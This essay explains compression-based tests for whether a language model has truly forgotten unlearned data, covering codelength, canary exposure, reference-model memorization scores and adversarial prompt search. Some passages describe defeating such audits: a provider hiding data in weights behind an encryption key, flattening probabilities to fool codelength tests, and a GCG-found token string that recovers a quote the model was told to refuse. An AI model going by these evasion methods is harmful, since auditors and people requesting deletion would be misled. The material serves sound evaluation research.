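# Compression-based tests for whether a model has forgotten unlearned data

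## What would it mean for a model to forget, and why measure it in bits?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose some of its training data without retraining it from scratch. A person may want a company to delete their data, including whatever a model has absorbed from it, or a developer may want a language model that can't help anyone make a pathogen. The obvious remedy for both is to delete the data and train a new model on the rest, but doing this for every request costs far too much with a large language model. So researchers have built cheaper methods that modify the existing model, usually by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

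It is hard to tell whether such a method has worked. A database has a row that one can delete and then look for. A model has no such row, and nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example in its weights, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). What one can do is count bits. Write the supposedly forgotten data down as briefly as possible, first without the model and then with its help. If the model still makes the job shorter, something of the data is left in it. ("Compression" here always means a short description of data. Shrinking a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware goes by the same name and is a different subject.)

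Suppose the training data contains one short biography of an invented novelist, Mara Velden, and no other document mentions her. Her inventor chose her birth year, 1962, at random from the 64 years between 1930 and 1993. The biography is the forget set, the data the model should lose, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The base model is trained on both. Applying an unlearning method to the base model produces the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms, except that it calls the retrained model the retain model.

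### Three things people mean by forgetting

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls for the unlearned model to behave like one retrained without Velden's biography. One could instead require that the model hold no information about the biography's content, so that nothing in its weights depends on whether she was born in 1962 or 1963. Or one could require only that the model never output her birth year.

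A model can easily meet one of these goals and fail another. The retrained model meets the first by definition, but it can still output 1962. It has no trace of Velden, yet if it answers with some year in the right range, it will be correct one time in 64. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues note that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce one that appears nowhere in its training data.

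The odds can be much better than one in 64. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 50 authors from a loose prompt. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975. Anyone who knew GPT-4's tendencies could have guessed those birth years without seeing the data. Maini and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to specify the birth year and other attributes in advance. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memory until one knows how often a model without the data would give it.

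The year can also be absent from the output but still present in the weights. If the base model is trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about Velden, it passes the output test, but a different prompt or a little further training may bring 1962 back. Information is hidden if some procedure can still extract it from the weights, and removed only if the weights no longer depend on it. Unlearning is shallow if it changes the output but leaves the information in the weights.

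An unlearning method can even reveal the answer by lowering its probability too far. For example, the unlearned model might give 1962 far less probability than 1961 or 1963, a dip the retrained model would not show. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this over-unlearning and worry that it reveals that the data was in the training set. With a birth year, it also reveals the year itself, because the correct year ranks last by probability.

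The opposite mismatch also occurs. A method that damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish on every subject may well remove all information about Velden, but the resulting model is very different from the retrained one.

Researchers disagree about when a model must lose knowledge entirely and when suppressing it is enough. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that data-protection law may demand real removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want more than suppression for hazardous knowledge, because a model without the knowledge would stay safe even after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its refusals. I think suppression may be enough for a model behind a company's interface, but I wouldn't rely on it for weights that anyone can download and alter.

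### The methods and the benchmarks

Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee as retraining. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, describe the standard way to make it cheaper: split the training data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and retrain only the sub-model whose shard held Velden. This works only if the developer set training up that way from the start. Approximate unlearning settles for a model close to the retrained one, in its weights or in its behaviour. Suppression leaves the information where it is and works on the output. Four particular methods come up again and again:

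- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, making the model worse at predicting it. Used alone it soon ruins the rest of the model as well, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), their own method, adds a brake. The push on an example fades as its probability falls below what the base model gave it, and the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower.
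- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues first published under the name CUT, disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text and holds them close to the original on harmless text.
- In-context unlearning, from Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, leaves the weights alone and puts the forgotten examples into the prompt with their labels changed.

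Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as removal and the other two methods as suppression, based on what the designers intended. They also review recent findings that many of the removal methods may work as suppression in practice.

The TOFU benchmark has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books and scores six properties, including verbatim recall, factual recall and whether one can tell that the text was in the training data. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but leave out its most sensitive parts.

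### Zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn "holds no information" into an exact condition. Let Y be the answer to a question, here Velden's birth year. It happened to be 1962, but the draw could have gone otherwise, so Y is a random variable. Let θ be the weights after training. They depend on Y, because the biography was in the training data. Let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the information about Y if and only if

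I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

I is mutual information, the difference between two uncertainties: I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)). The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y without other information. With 64 equally likely years, that is 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. H(Y | U(θ)) is the average number of bits still needed after unlimited study of the unlearned weights. If the weights always narrow the year down to four equally likely candidates, 2 bits are still needed, so the weights hold 4 bits of information about the year. If the mutual information is zero, all 64 years remain equally likely.

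Someone could train 64 base models on data that differ only in Velden's birth year, so that the models differ only because of that year and the ordinary randomness of training. They could then unlearn the biography from each model and shuffle the results. If anyone with unlimited computing power could match the models to the years better than by chance, the weights would still contain information about the birth year. Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. After unlearning, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the true answer were 1949.

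In-context unlearning fails this condition because it doesn't change the weights, so U(θ) = θ and the model keeps every bit the base model held. Refusal training can fail it just as badly. The condition concerns only content, so a model would still satisfy it if its behaviour made it obvious that it had once trained on a biography of Velden, provided nobody could tell the year. In that respect, the condition is weaker than requiring a match with the retrained model.

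The criterion also needs a fact that nobody can work out from the rest of the data. If the retain set included a line about Velden starting school in 1968, even the weights of a model retrained without her biography would depend on her birth year, and the mutual information would not be zero. Deeb and Roger therefore limit the criterion to answers that are practically impossible to guess, and one of the datasets they built for their extraction experiments pairs random names with random years of birth.

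The more awkward difficulty is that mutual information describes a whole population of possible models, while an auditor has only one model and one birth year. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *How much do language models memorize?*, because entropy can't be measured from a single sample. They instead use the length of a description, which makes sense for a single text and a single model.

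### Codelength

If a model gives a text probability p, the codelength of the text under that model is −log₂ p bits. Each halving of the probability costs one more bit. Here is what Velden's year would cost under four imaginary models:

| Model | Probability of "1962" | Codelength |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| Retrained | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| Unlearned, mildly | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Unlearned, too hard | 1/4096 | 12 bits |

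The mildly unlearned model needs 3 fewer bits than the retrained one to encode the year, so it still retains some information about it. For longer texts, the model predicts one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the bits for each token are added up. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the total as the sum of −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all tokens.

These codelengths are the lengths of real messages, which arithmetic coding produces. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, with widths proportional to the probabilities the model gives them. The sender keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides it in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gives "19" a probability of 1/2 and then "62" a probability of 1/32, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2 and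 then to 1/64. The sender then transmits the binary digits of a number inside the last slice, which takes about six digits. A receiver with the same model can draw the same slices and recover the tokens. According to the formula in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), with ideal arithmetic the whole message is less than two bits longer than the codelength, however long the text is.

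They also stress that average codelength is the log-loss, which language models are trained to reduce. Unlearning by gradient ascent maximizes this loss on the forget set, so it directly increases the codelength that an auditor might want to measure. A long codelength afterwards may show only that the optimizer raised the loss.

In the last row of the table, encoding the year takes 12 bits using the over-unlearned model's probabilities in the ordinary way, but only 6 bits with no model at all. Those probabilities can also be used differently. Suppose the model ranked the true year last for each of a thousand such authors. The one-sentence instruction "for each author, take the year the model ranks least likely" would then recover all thousand years.

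### The shortest description

This suggests asking for the shortest description under any reading. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x | M) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use a model M. Morris and colleagues base their definition of memorization on the difference K(x) − K(x | M), which is the number of bits saved in describing x when the model is available. They estimate both terms from model probabilities because they cannot compute either exactly.

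The definition doesn't specify a programming language. Changing the language shifts K by a constant, which hardly matters for a long text. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's opinion that the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically unique for reasonable choices of language. But the constant matters a lot for short strings. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, criticizes a popular way of estimating the complexity of very short strings because it ignores a constant much larger than 100 bits when the values being estimated are below 20. Velden's birth year is only 6 bits, so it makes no sense to ask for its Kolmogorov complexity. A sensible test would use many people at once, since the birth years of a thousand invented authors come to 6,000 bits.

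There is one more question of bookkeeping, namely who pays for the model. The minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between models, charges for it in full. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines the total as L(M) + L(D | M), the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) a sender called Alice transmits the parameters first and then the data encoded with them. For large language models the first term swamps everything. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, squeezed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. With the model's own size added, the figure was 1,408.9%. (Prequential coding, which trains the model as the data comes in, never has to send the weights.)

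A test of forgetting rightly leaves out L(M) and counts only L(D | M), because the auditor already has the unlearned model and wants to know what it contributes. But a prompt that the tester has tuned, or a change to the weights made during the test, is not part of that model, so its bits should be counted in the description.

### Why a search can show presence and not absence

Let x be the list of a thousand birth years, each drawn at random from 64, so that x takes 6,000 bits to write out plainly. We fix a decoding procedure before drawing the years. The procedure may use the unlearned model, and it turns each bit string into at most one list. There are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and fewer than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁻ᶜ bit strings shorter than 6,000 − c bits. So if the model does not depend on the years, the chance that x has a description more than c bits shorter than the plain one is less than 2⁻ᶜ. For a saving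 of more than 20 bits, that chance is less than one in a million. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same counting argument for strings in general. Consistent with this argument, Llama 2's "compressed" output on random data was 3.2% longer than the input in tests by Delétang and colleagues.

Deeb and Roger's condition of zero mutual information means exactly that the model does not depend on the years. A single short description is evidence against that condition. Nobody has to prove that it is the shortest, because a shorter one would only strengthen the evidence. The length of any description that works is an upper bound on K(x | M), and a bound well below 6,000 bits is enough, for practical purposes, to reject the condition.

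This argument depends on two conditions. First, the tester must choose the procedure without looking at the years, or else count the bits needed to specify the choice, which is about 10 for picking the best of a thousand decoders. Second, the tester must know how many bits it takes to describe the list without the model. This is easy to work out for random years but not for real people, because birth years follow demography and names go in and out of fashion. A description of 5,500 bits might then reflect nothing more than good general knowledge, so with real data the tester has to compare the model with a retrained one, or with something that can stand in for one.

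Now suppose the tester tries every prompt and decoder they can think of and never gets below 6,000 bits. They have learned only that K(x | M) is at most about 6,000, which they knew before they started. They would need a lower bound, and there is no general way to get one. Vitányi gives the classical proof. Suppose some program could compute the complexity of every string. Then a second program could go through the strings in order and output the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. The second program consists of the first plus the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, so it is far shorter than a million bits. Yet it outputs a string that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits. This contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist.

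One can still approach K from above by running all programs up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, noting the shortest one that has produced x, and then allowing more steps. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but in Vitányi's words "we never know how close we are to it".

This rules out only a method that works for all strings, while an auditor cares about one. But a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* relates to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, covers that case too. It shows that a sound formal theory cannot prove that a particular string is more complex than the theory itself, up to a constant. So for lists beyond a certain size, the theory cannot prove that any particular one is incompressible, even though nearly all of them are.

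Suppose, as a practical example, that someone stores the thousand birth years in the weights, encrypted with a 128-bit key. With the key, a description of x takes 128 bits plus a short decryption routine. Without it, every test the auditor can feasibly run gives 6,000 bits. I know of no reason to think that gradient ascent or NPO does anything like this by accident, but a dishonest provider could do it on purpose. Xue and colleagues warn of adversaries who pass verification while secretly keeping the data.

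A failed search still has some value because it shows that these particular decoders, with this much computing power, found nothing. The result is stronger evidence if the search tries more varied decoders and uses more computing power. If the tester limits the question to a finite class, such as all prompts of up to three tokens, they can try every member and get a definite answer for that class. The retrained model is the only case where we can be sure that no description will beat 6,000 bits by more than luck. We can be sure because we know which data it was trained on, which we couldn't have established by measuring its weights.

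## Can codelength tell memorized text from text the model merely predicts well?

A model may need few bits for a text because it trained on that text, or because the text is easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that a model should need fewer bits for "Mary had a little lamb" than for "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Codelength alone therefore can't show that a model memorized a text. One has to compare it with the text's codelength under a model that never saw the text.

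### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini and colleagues planted a text for which the right comparison is obvious. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network of about 600,000 weights on the result. Then they computed the codelength of that sentence under the trained model, did the same for every other nine-digit number, and sorted the billion sentences from cheapest to dearest. The secret's place in the list is its rank, and its exposure is

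exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

The planted number ranked first, at 14.63 bits, and 281265117, which differs from it in one digit, ranked second, at 18.56 bits. The first term of the formula is 29.9 for a billion candidates, and the second term is zero at rank 1, so the exposure was 29.9 bits, the highest possible. The exposure would have been 19.9 bits at rank 1,000 and 1 bit halfway down the list.

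Exposure is a saving in description length. Anyone with the model can rebuild the sorted list of candidates, so "first in the list" is enough to identify a number that would otherwise take 29.9 bits to write down. Arithmetic coding with the same model still needs up to 14.63 bits, so it saves only about half as much. Ranking saves more bits because it depends only on the order of the candidates, not on how much probability the model gives the secret.

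If a model never saw the number, the number's rank is random, so its exposure reaches c bits or more with a chance of about 2⁻ᶜ, the same odds as for any other short description. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculates that pure guessing gives a batch of planted secrets a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44. Jagielski also relates exposure to differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. A smaller value of the parameter ε makes the guarantee stricter, and the median exposure gives a lower bound on ε: ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1). If the median is 11 bits, ε is at least 6.9, and an attacker can pick a cut-off that flags planted secrets about a thousand times as often as unplanted ones.

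In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) used exposure to check unlearning. They trained a network on a copy of *Alice in Wonderland* to which they had added many repetitions of a sentence where Alice gives her telephone number, and then tried to remove the number. Their method calculates a single correction to the weights to mimic training with a harmless phrase in place of the digits. Before unlearning, the average exposure was between 43 and 109 bits, depending on the length of the number. One more round of ordinary training on the corrected text left it between 31 and 57 bits, while their corrections brought it below 0.001.

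(Some of these values are higher than the formula allows. A five-digit number has only 100,000 candidates, so its exposure can't exceed 16.6 bits, yet the average was 43. When there are too many candidates to rank, Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the codelengths of a sample and extrapolate, and that estimate has no upper limit.)

A model trained without the number would rarely give it an exposure near zero, because the formula gives zero only to the candidate ranked last. An exposure of 0.001 puts the number behind 99.9% of the alternatives, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand runs. Warnecke and colleagues list retraining at zero too, "by design", although guessing should give a median of 1. It is unclear how literally to take their zeros, because they also describe one unlearned number as moving close to the centre of the distribution, where its exposure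 would be about 1. In any case, zero is the wrong target, because a number that reliably ranks last is as easy to find as one that ranks first. Warnecke and colleagues also tried three replacement phrases for each number and kept the one with the lowest exposure, which favours over-unlearning.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure, ranking planted codes against alternatives, because the ranking can pick up slight memorization when the model's generated text shows none. Exposure works well for a secret that the tester drew at random from a known list, so it can be part of an audit. But nobody can list the other texts that might equally well have appeared in place of a biography or a chapter of a novel.

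### Bits saved over a reference model

Morris and colleagues replace the list with a second model. The target is the model under test, and the reference model stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. Write H(x | M) for the length of the shortest description of x that can use M, the quantity written K(x | M) above. The unintended memorization of x is then

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, target).

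The first term is the text's codelength given only the general knowledge in the reference, and the second is its codelength given the target as well. For a nursery rhyme, both terms are small and the difference is close to zero. If the text contains a random telephone number that the target has stored, the difference is larger because only the target helps encode the digits.

Morris and colleagues estimate both terms from probabilities. For the first they take −log₂ p_ref(x), the ordinary codelength under the reference model. For the second they let the sender use whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability, which costs −log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_target(x)). Subtracting,

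−log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_target(x)) = max(0, log₂ [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)]).

So the estimate is the number of times you have to double the reference's probability to reach the target's, or zero if the target's is lower. If a base model assigns probability 0.95 to Velden's birth year and the reference assigns 1/64, the estimate is log₂(0.95 × 64), or 5.9 of the 6 bits.

The estimate uses whichever model gives the shorter code for the whole text, so it can miss a memorized secret within it. Suppose the target is a small model that needs 40 bits more than the reference to encode the ordinary prose of an email, but 30 bits less to encode the account number inside it. Over the whole email the target is 10 bits worse, so the score is zero even though the model has stored the account number. An auditor concerned with the account number should score it alone, given the words before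 it.

### How much a model can hold

A text usually mixes general patterns that a model can learn with details it can only store. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a configuration file full of random access keys, which contains plenty of information but almost nothing to learn from. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models only on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. No reference model can predict these sequences better than the uniform distribution, so the first term is known exactly. For 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, it is 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and every bit the target model saves relative to that total is due to memorization.

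As the dataset grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off. This maximum was higher for larger models, by about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable weight). Storing the weights in full instead of half precision doubled their size but raised the maximum only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no memorized data.

Other set-ups give quite different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the procedure on random labels with another family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier estimate of 2 bits for invented biographies seen a thousand times each, and 1 bit for those seen a hundred times. They argue that short training and little tuning have made capacity look smaller than it is. In their own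 experiments on random facts, with up to 40,000 passes over the data, the width a one-layer model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Width understates the model's growth, because the model also has a table with an entry for every entity, and in their set-up that table grows with the number of facts. Still, the result is a good reason to treat 3.6 as what one training recipe achieved, not as a limit.

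Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. When there was more text than the model could store, unintended memorization fell as the model came to rely on general patterns, which did not happen with random tokens. The researchers also gave the models the openings of training texts and checked whether the models continued them word for word. For large training sets, the success rate dropped to the rate for unseen texts. At that point, a correct continuation is no evidence that the model stored the text, and deleting the text from the training data would hardly change how often such continuations appear.

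Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, found much the same in models that other people had trained. They tested whether a phrase was likely only after the text that precedes it in the training data, or also after thousands of random openings. The original opening reduced the codelength of "South Atlantic Sea Zone", from what looks like a game's data file, by about 12 bits, but reduced that of the end of a sentence about a tributary of Saginaw Bay by only 1.5 bits. In the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test classifies as memorized were merely common. They add that unlearning will largely fail on such sequences, because no particular document causes the model to predict them.

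At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold roughly 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If that capacity were spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, each token would get about 0.0019 bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would get 192 bits, enough for perhaps a couple of sentences.

This calculation shows that the model can't have stored most of its training data, but it doesn't show whether the model stored a particular document. A model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly, and the same 28.8 billion bits could hold more than 900 million random nine-digit numbers. Presumably much less is free in practice. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity available for random facts is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count, because structured knowledge crowds them out. Even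 so, a thousandth of the total could hold the telephone numbers of a large city.

### Which reference?

The score depends on the reference model. Suppose the target needs 160 bits for a paragraph. If a small, weak reference needs 300, the score is 140 bits, but most of that may only reflect that the target is better at predicting English. If a much larger reference needs 150, the score is 0, and some real memorization may be missed because the larger model predicts so well. If the reference was trained on the paragraph, it may need only 20 bits, and then even a target that recites the paragraph perfectly scores at most 20. This last problem matters in practice because it's hard to find a strong language model that has certainly not seen a given public web page.

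The natural reference for testing unlearning is the retrained model, which matches the target in size and general knowledge. If the retrained model encodes the paragraph in 200 bits and the target uses 160, the target saves 40 bits. However, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns against treating a retrained model as a gold standard. The retain set may contain information related to the forget set, and another equally valid training run would have produced a different model. If one retrained model uses 200 bits and another uses 185, a saving of 10 bits is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

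The way round this is to train many models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x).

For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models had therefore seen any given document and 300 had not, so the same models could be used to test every document. They measured performance as the share of tokens predicted correctly. If performance is instead measured by the logarithm of the probability, the definition gives the average number of bits that training on x saves, which Morris and colleagues treat as a special case of their own measure.

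A news item set entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two near-identical notices about stock options scored under 0.04, because models that hadn't trained on one of them had learned the template from similar notices. Some very hard texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them never learned them.

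The stock-option notices suggest that counterfactual memorization can miss a privacy risk. If someone's address appears in a thousand posts, leaving any one of them out of training barely changes the model, so each post has a counterfactual memorization near zero even though the model can reproduce the address. The comparison therefore has to leave out the whole forget set at once, including every copy.

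Training four hundred models is practical only if they are small. To check their less compute-intensive measure against the counterfactual one, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a 124-million-parameter model for each of 50 test phrases, and repeat that for every random seed. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough for ranking phrases but hardly enough to certify that a model has forgotten any one of them. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter definition, contextual memorization, which counts a text as memorized only if the model predicts it better than models trained on the remaining data ever do. This definition makes it easier to say that a model hasn't memorized something, which may not be what a person requesting deletion wants.

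### What unlearning does to the score

In the best case, a good retrained model is available as the reference. It might encode a passage from the forget set in 200 bits, compared with 20 bits for the base model and 400 bits for the model after unlearning by gradient ascent.

| Model | Codelength | log₂ [p_target / p_ref] | Estimated memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 bits | 180 | 180 bits |
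| Unlearned | 400 bits | −200 | 0 bits |

By this estimate, the unlearned model has memorized none of the passage, but the max in the formula gives zero for any codelength at or above the reference's 200 bits. Gradient ascent raises the codelength, so it pushes the estimate toward zero.

The 400 bits may also be a trace of over-unlearning. The auditor can check this by measuring similar passages from outside the training data. If the unlearned model needs about 400 bits for those too, unlearning has probably just damaged the model in general. If it needs only about 200, the high codelength is specific to the forgotten passage. Some benchmarks penalize over-unlearning. The MUSE privacy score, which *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also uses, measures how well an attack can tell forgotten texts from others in the unlearned model, then subtracts the result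 for the retrained model. The ideal score is zero, and unlearning too little or too much can move the score away from it.

One could repair the estimate by measuring the distance from 200 bits in both directions. The developer could still get a score of zero by stopping gradient ascent when the passage reaches 200 bits. The repair fixes the crude failure but leaves a more basic one, which is that a text's probability comes from the last step of the model's computation.

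Suppose an activation in the base model depends on Velden's birth year, and later weights turn that activation into a high score for "1962". Unlearning could lower the score by weakening those weights or reversing their sign, without changing the activation. The codelength of the year would then rise, but restoring a few weights would recover the answer. Morris and colleagues' definition would catch this, because the shortest description of the text may use the target model in any way, including "restore these weights and read off the year". Their estimate fails as a test of forgetting because it uses only the probabilities the model outputs as it stands.

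*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method based on the principle that the unlearned model should predict whatever the retrained model would. It therefore rejects refusals, uniform guessing and low probability as general targets. For example, a retrained model that knows nothing about Mara Velden might still put 60% on English when asked which language she wrote in, because most of the novelists in its data wrote in English. The paper proves that if the retrained model gives some set of answers a probability ρ, and unlearning forces that probability down to α or less, the two models' predictions must differ by at least ρ − α in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Pushing English below 5% would leave an error of at least 0.55. Suppressing only the exact wording of the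 biography still lets paraphrases through, and suppressing more widely removes answers that the retain set supports.

Cong and colleagues argue that one should subtract log p_base − log p_retrained from each answer's score. This is the logarithm in Morris and colleagues' estimate, with the retrained model as the reference and no cutoff at zero. Since the retrained model isn't available, Cong and colleagues approximate the difference with two small assistant models. One is trained on the forget set and similar retained material, and the other on the similar retained material alone. During generation, their method subtracts the first assistant's scores from the base model's scores and adds the second's. The method had the best overall score in five of six main settings on TOFU.

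Matching the retrained model's predictions is a sensible goal for what users see, and it rules out overshooting, but it doesn't remove stored information. The base model stays frozen, so its weights still contain everything they held about the forget set. The first assistant has also trained on the forget set, so the complete system now contains that material twice. An auditor who saw only the output probabilities could still find them close to those of a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly concludes that output tests in general are useful for measuring what leaks through an interface, but too weak to be the only sign of success when the aim is to remove the data's influence from the model.

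## How short a prompt can still bring the text back?

The codelength of a text depends on what comes before it. A model that gives a biography a low probability after one prompt may recite it after another, so an auditor can search for a prompt that produces the text. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for the shortest such prompt, allowing any string of tokens, even a meaningless one. They argue that if four tokens make a model output a twelve-token sentence, the sentence must be stored somehow in the weights.

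The short-prompt test was meant to be one that a court could use in a copyright dispute. The usual test checks whether a model continues a passage's opening word for word, and a developer can defeat it by blocking the exact continuation. A developer can also defeat a codelength test by dividing all the model's scores by ten, which flattens its probabilities. Any text that the model used to predict confidently then takes more bits to encode, but the most likely token at each step is the same as before, so the model still recites whatever it recited.

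Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio (ACR):

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

The compression ratio of a text y is |y|/|x*|, where |y| is the text's length in tokens and x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model M output exactly y. The model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has only one output. A text counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold τ(y), which may differ from text to text. The threshold is 1 in all the experiments, so a text counts as memorized if any prompt shorter than the text reproduces it exactly. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the model as the computer that runs it.

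### The search for a prompt

It is impossible to try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² prompts of five tokens alone. The search procedure, MiniPrompt, starts with five random tokens and improves them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm from research on jailbreaks. GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising replacements for each token. It then makes a batch of new prompts, each with one token changed, keeps the one that makes the target text most likely, and repeats.

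If the prompt produces the text within 200 steps, MiniPrompt starts again with one token fewer. Otherwise it adds five tokens and starts again, allowing 20% more steps each time the prompt gets longer. For a text of 24 tokens, the search might fail at 5 tokens, succeed at 10, 9 and 8, and fail at 7. The next length to try would be 12, which is longer than a prompt that already works, so the search stops at 8 and the ratio is 3. With a small model on one graphics card, the search takes a few minutes for a highly compressible text and up to about ten hours for one that is hard to compress.

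Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the ratio on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, using four kinds of text. These are the results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Text | In the training data? | Average ratio | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotes | Yes, many times | 1.17 | 47% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Yes | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press news, November 2023 | No | 0.40 | 0% |
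| Random tokens | No | 0.21 | 0% |

The Wikipedia sentences that passed, such as a stock description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis, appear all over the web. Larger models compressed more of the quotes, from 15% at 410 million parameters to 56% at 12 billion.

The random strings were almost certain to pass this check, by the same counting argument that applies to random birth years. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so for any model, only about one random string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt. The news sentences are a better check, because English is far from random and a short prompt might well make a model produce a sentence it had never seen. In this test, no prompt shorter than the news sentence produced it.

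### After unlearning

The first unlearning test used a model that clearly hadn't forgotten anything. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and let MiniPrompt add tokens to the request. Two extra tokens, "Iron imper", made the model produce one that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". They then used the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message, to tell the model to abstain from famous quotes. This is a cruder kind of in-context unlearning than relabelling the examples to be forgotten. The model refused, even with the two extra tokens, but a new search found a different short string, "impro ",persistence", that brought the same quote back.

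The paper reports an average compression ratio over five quotes of 6.54 with the unlearning prompt and 4.74 without it. But it also says the prompt made compression slightly harder, which should lower the ratio, so the labels are probably swapped. Every quote's ratio stayed above 1 in both conditions, as it should when the model's weights haven't changed.

Researchers tested gradient ascent, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights, on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on all the pairs and then ran gradient ascent on 5% of them. After 16 steps, little more than one pass through those 200 pairs, the model couldn't complete a single answer exactly. At 20 steps, it said one author's parents were an environmental scientist and an architect, when the data had a real estate agent and a doctor. Yet after exact completion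 had disappeared, MiniPrompt could still compress a considerable part of the forget set, meaning it found prompts shorter than the text they brought back.

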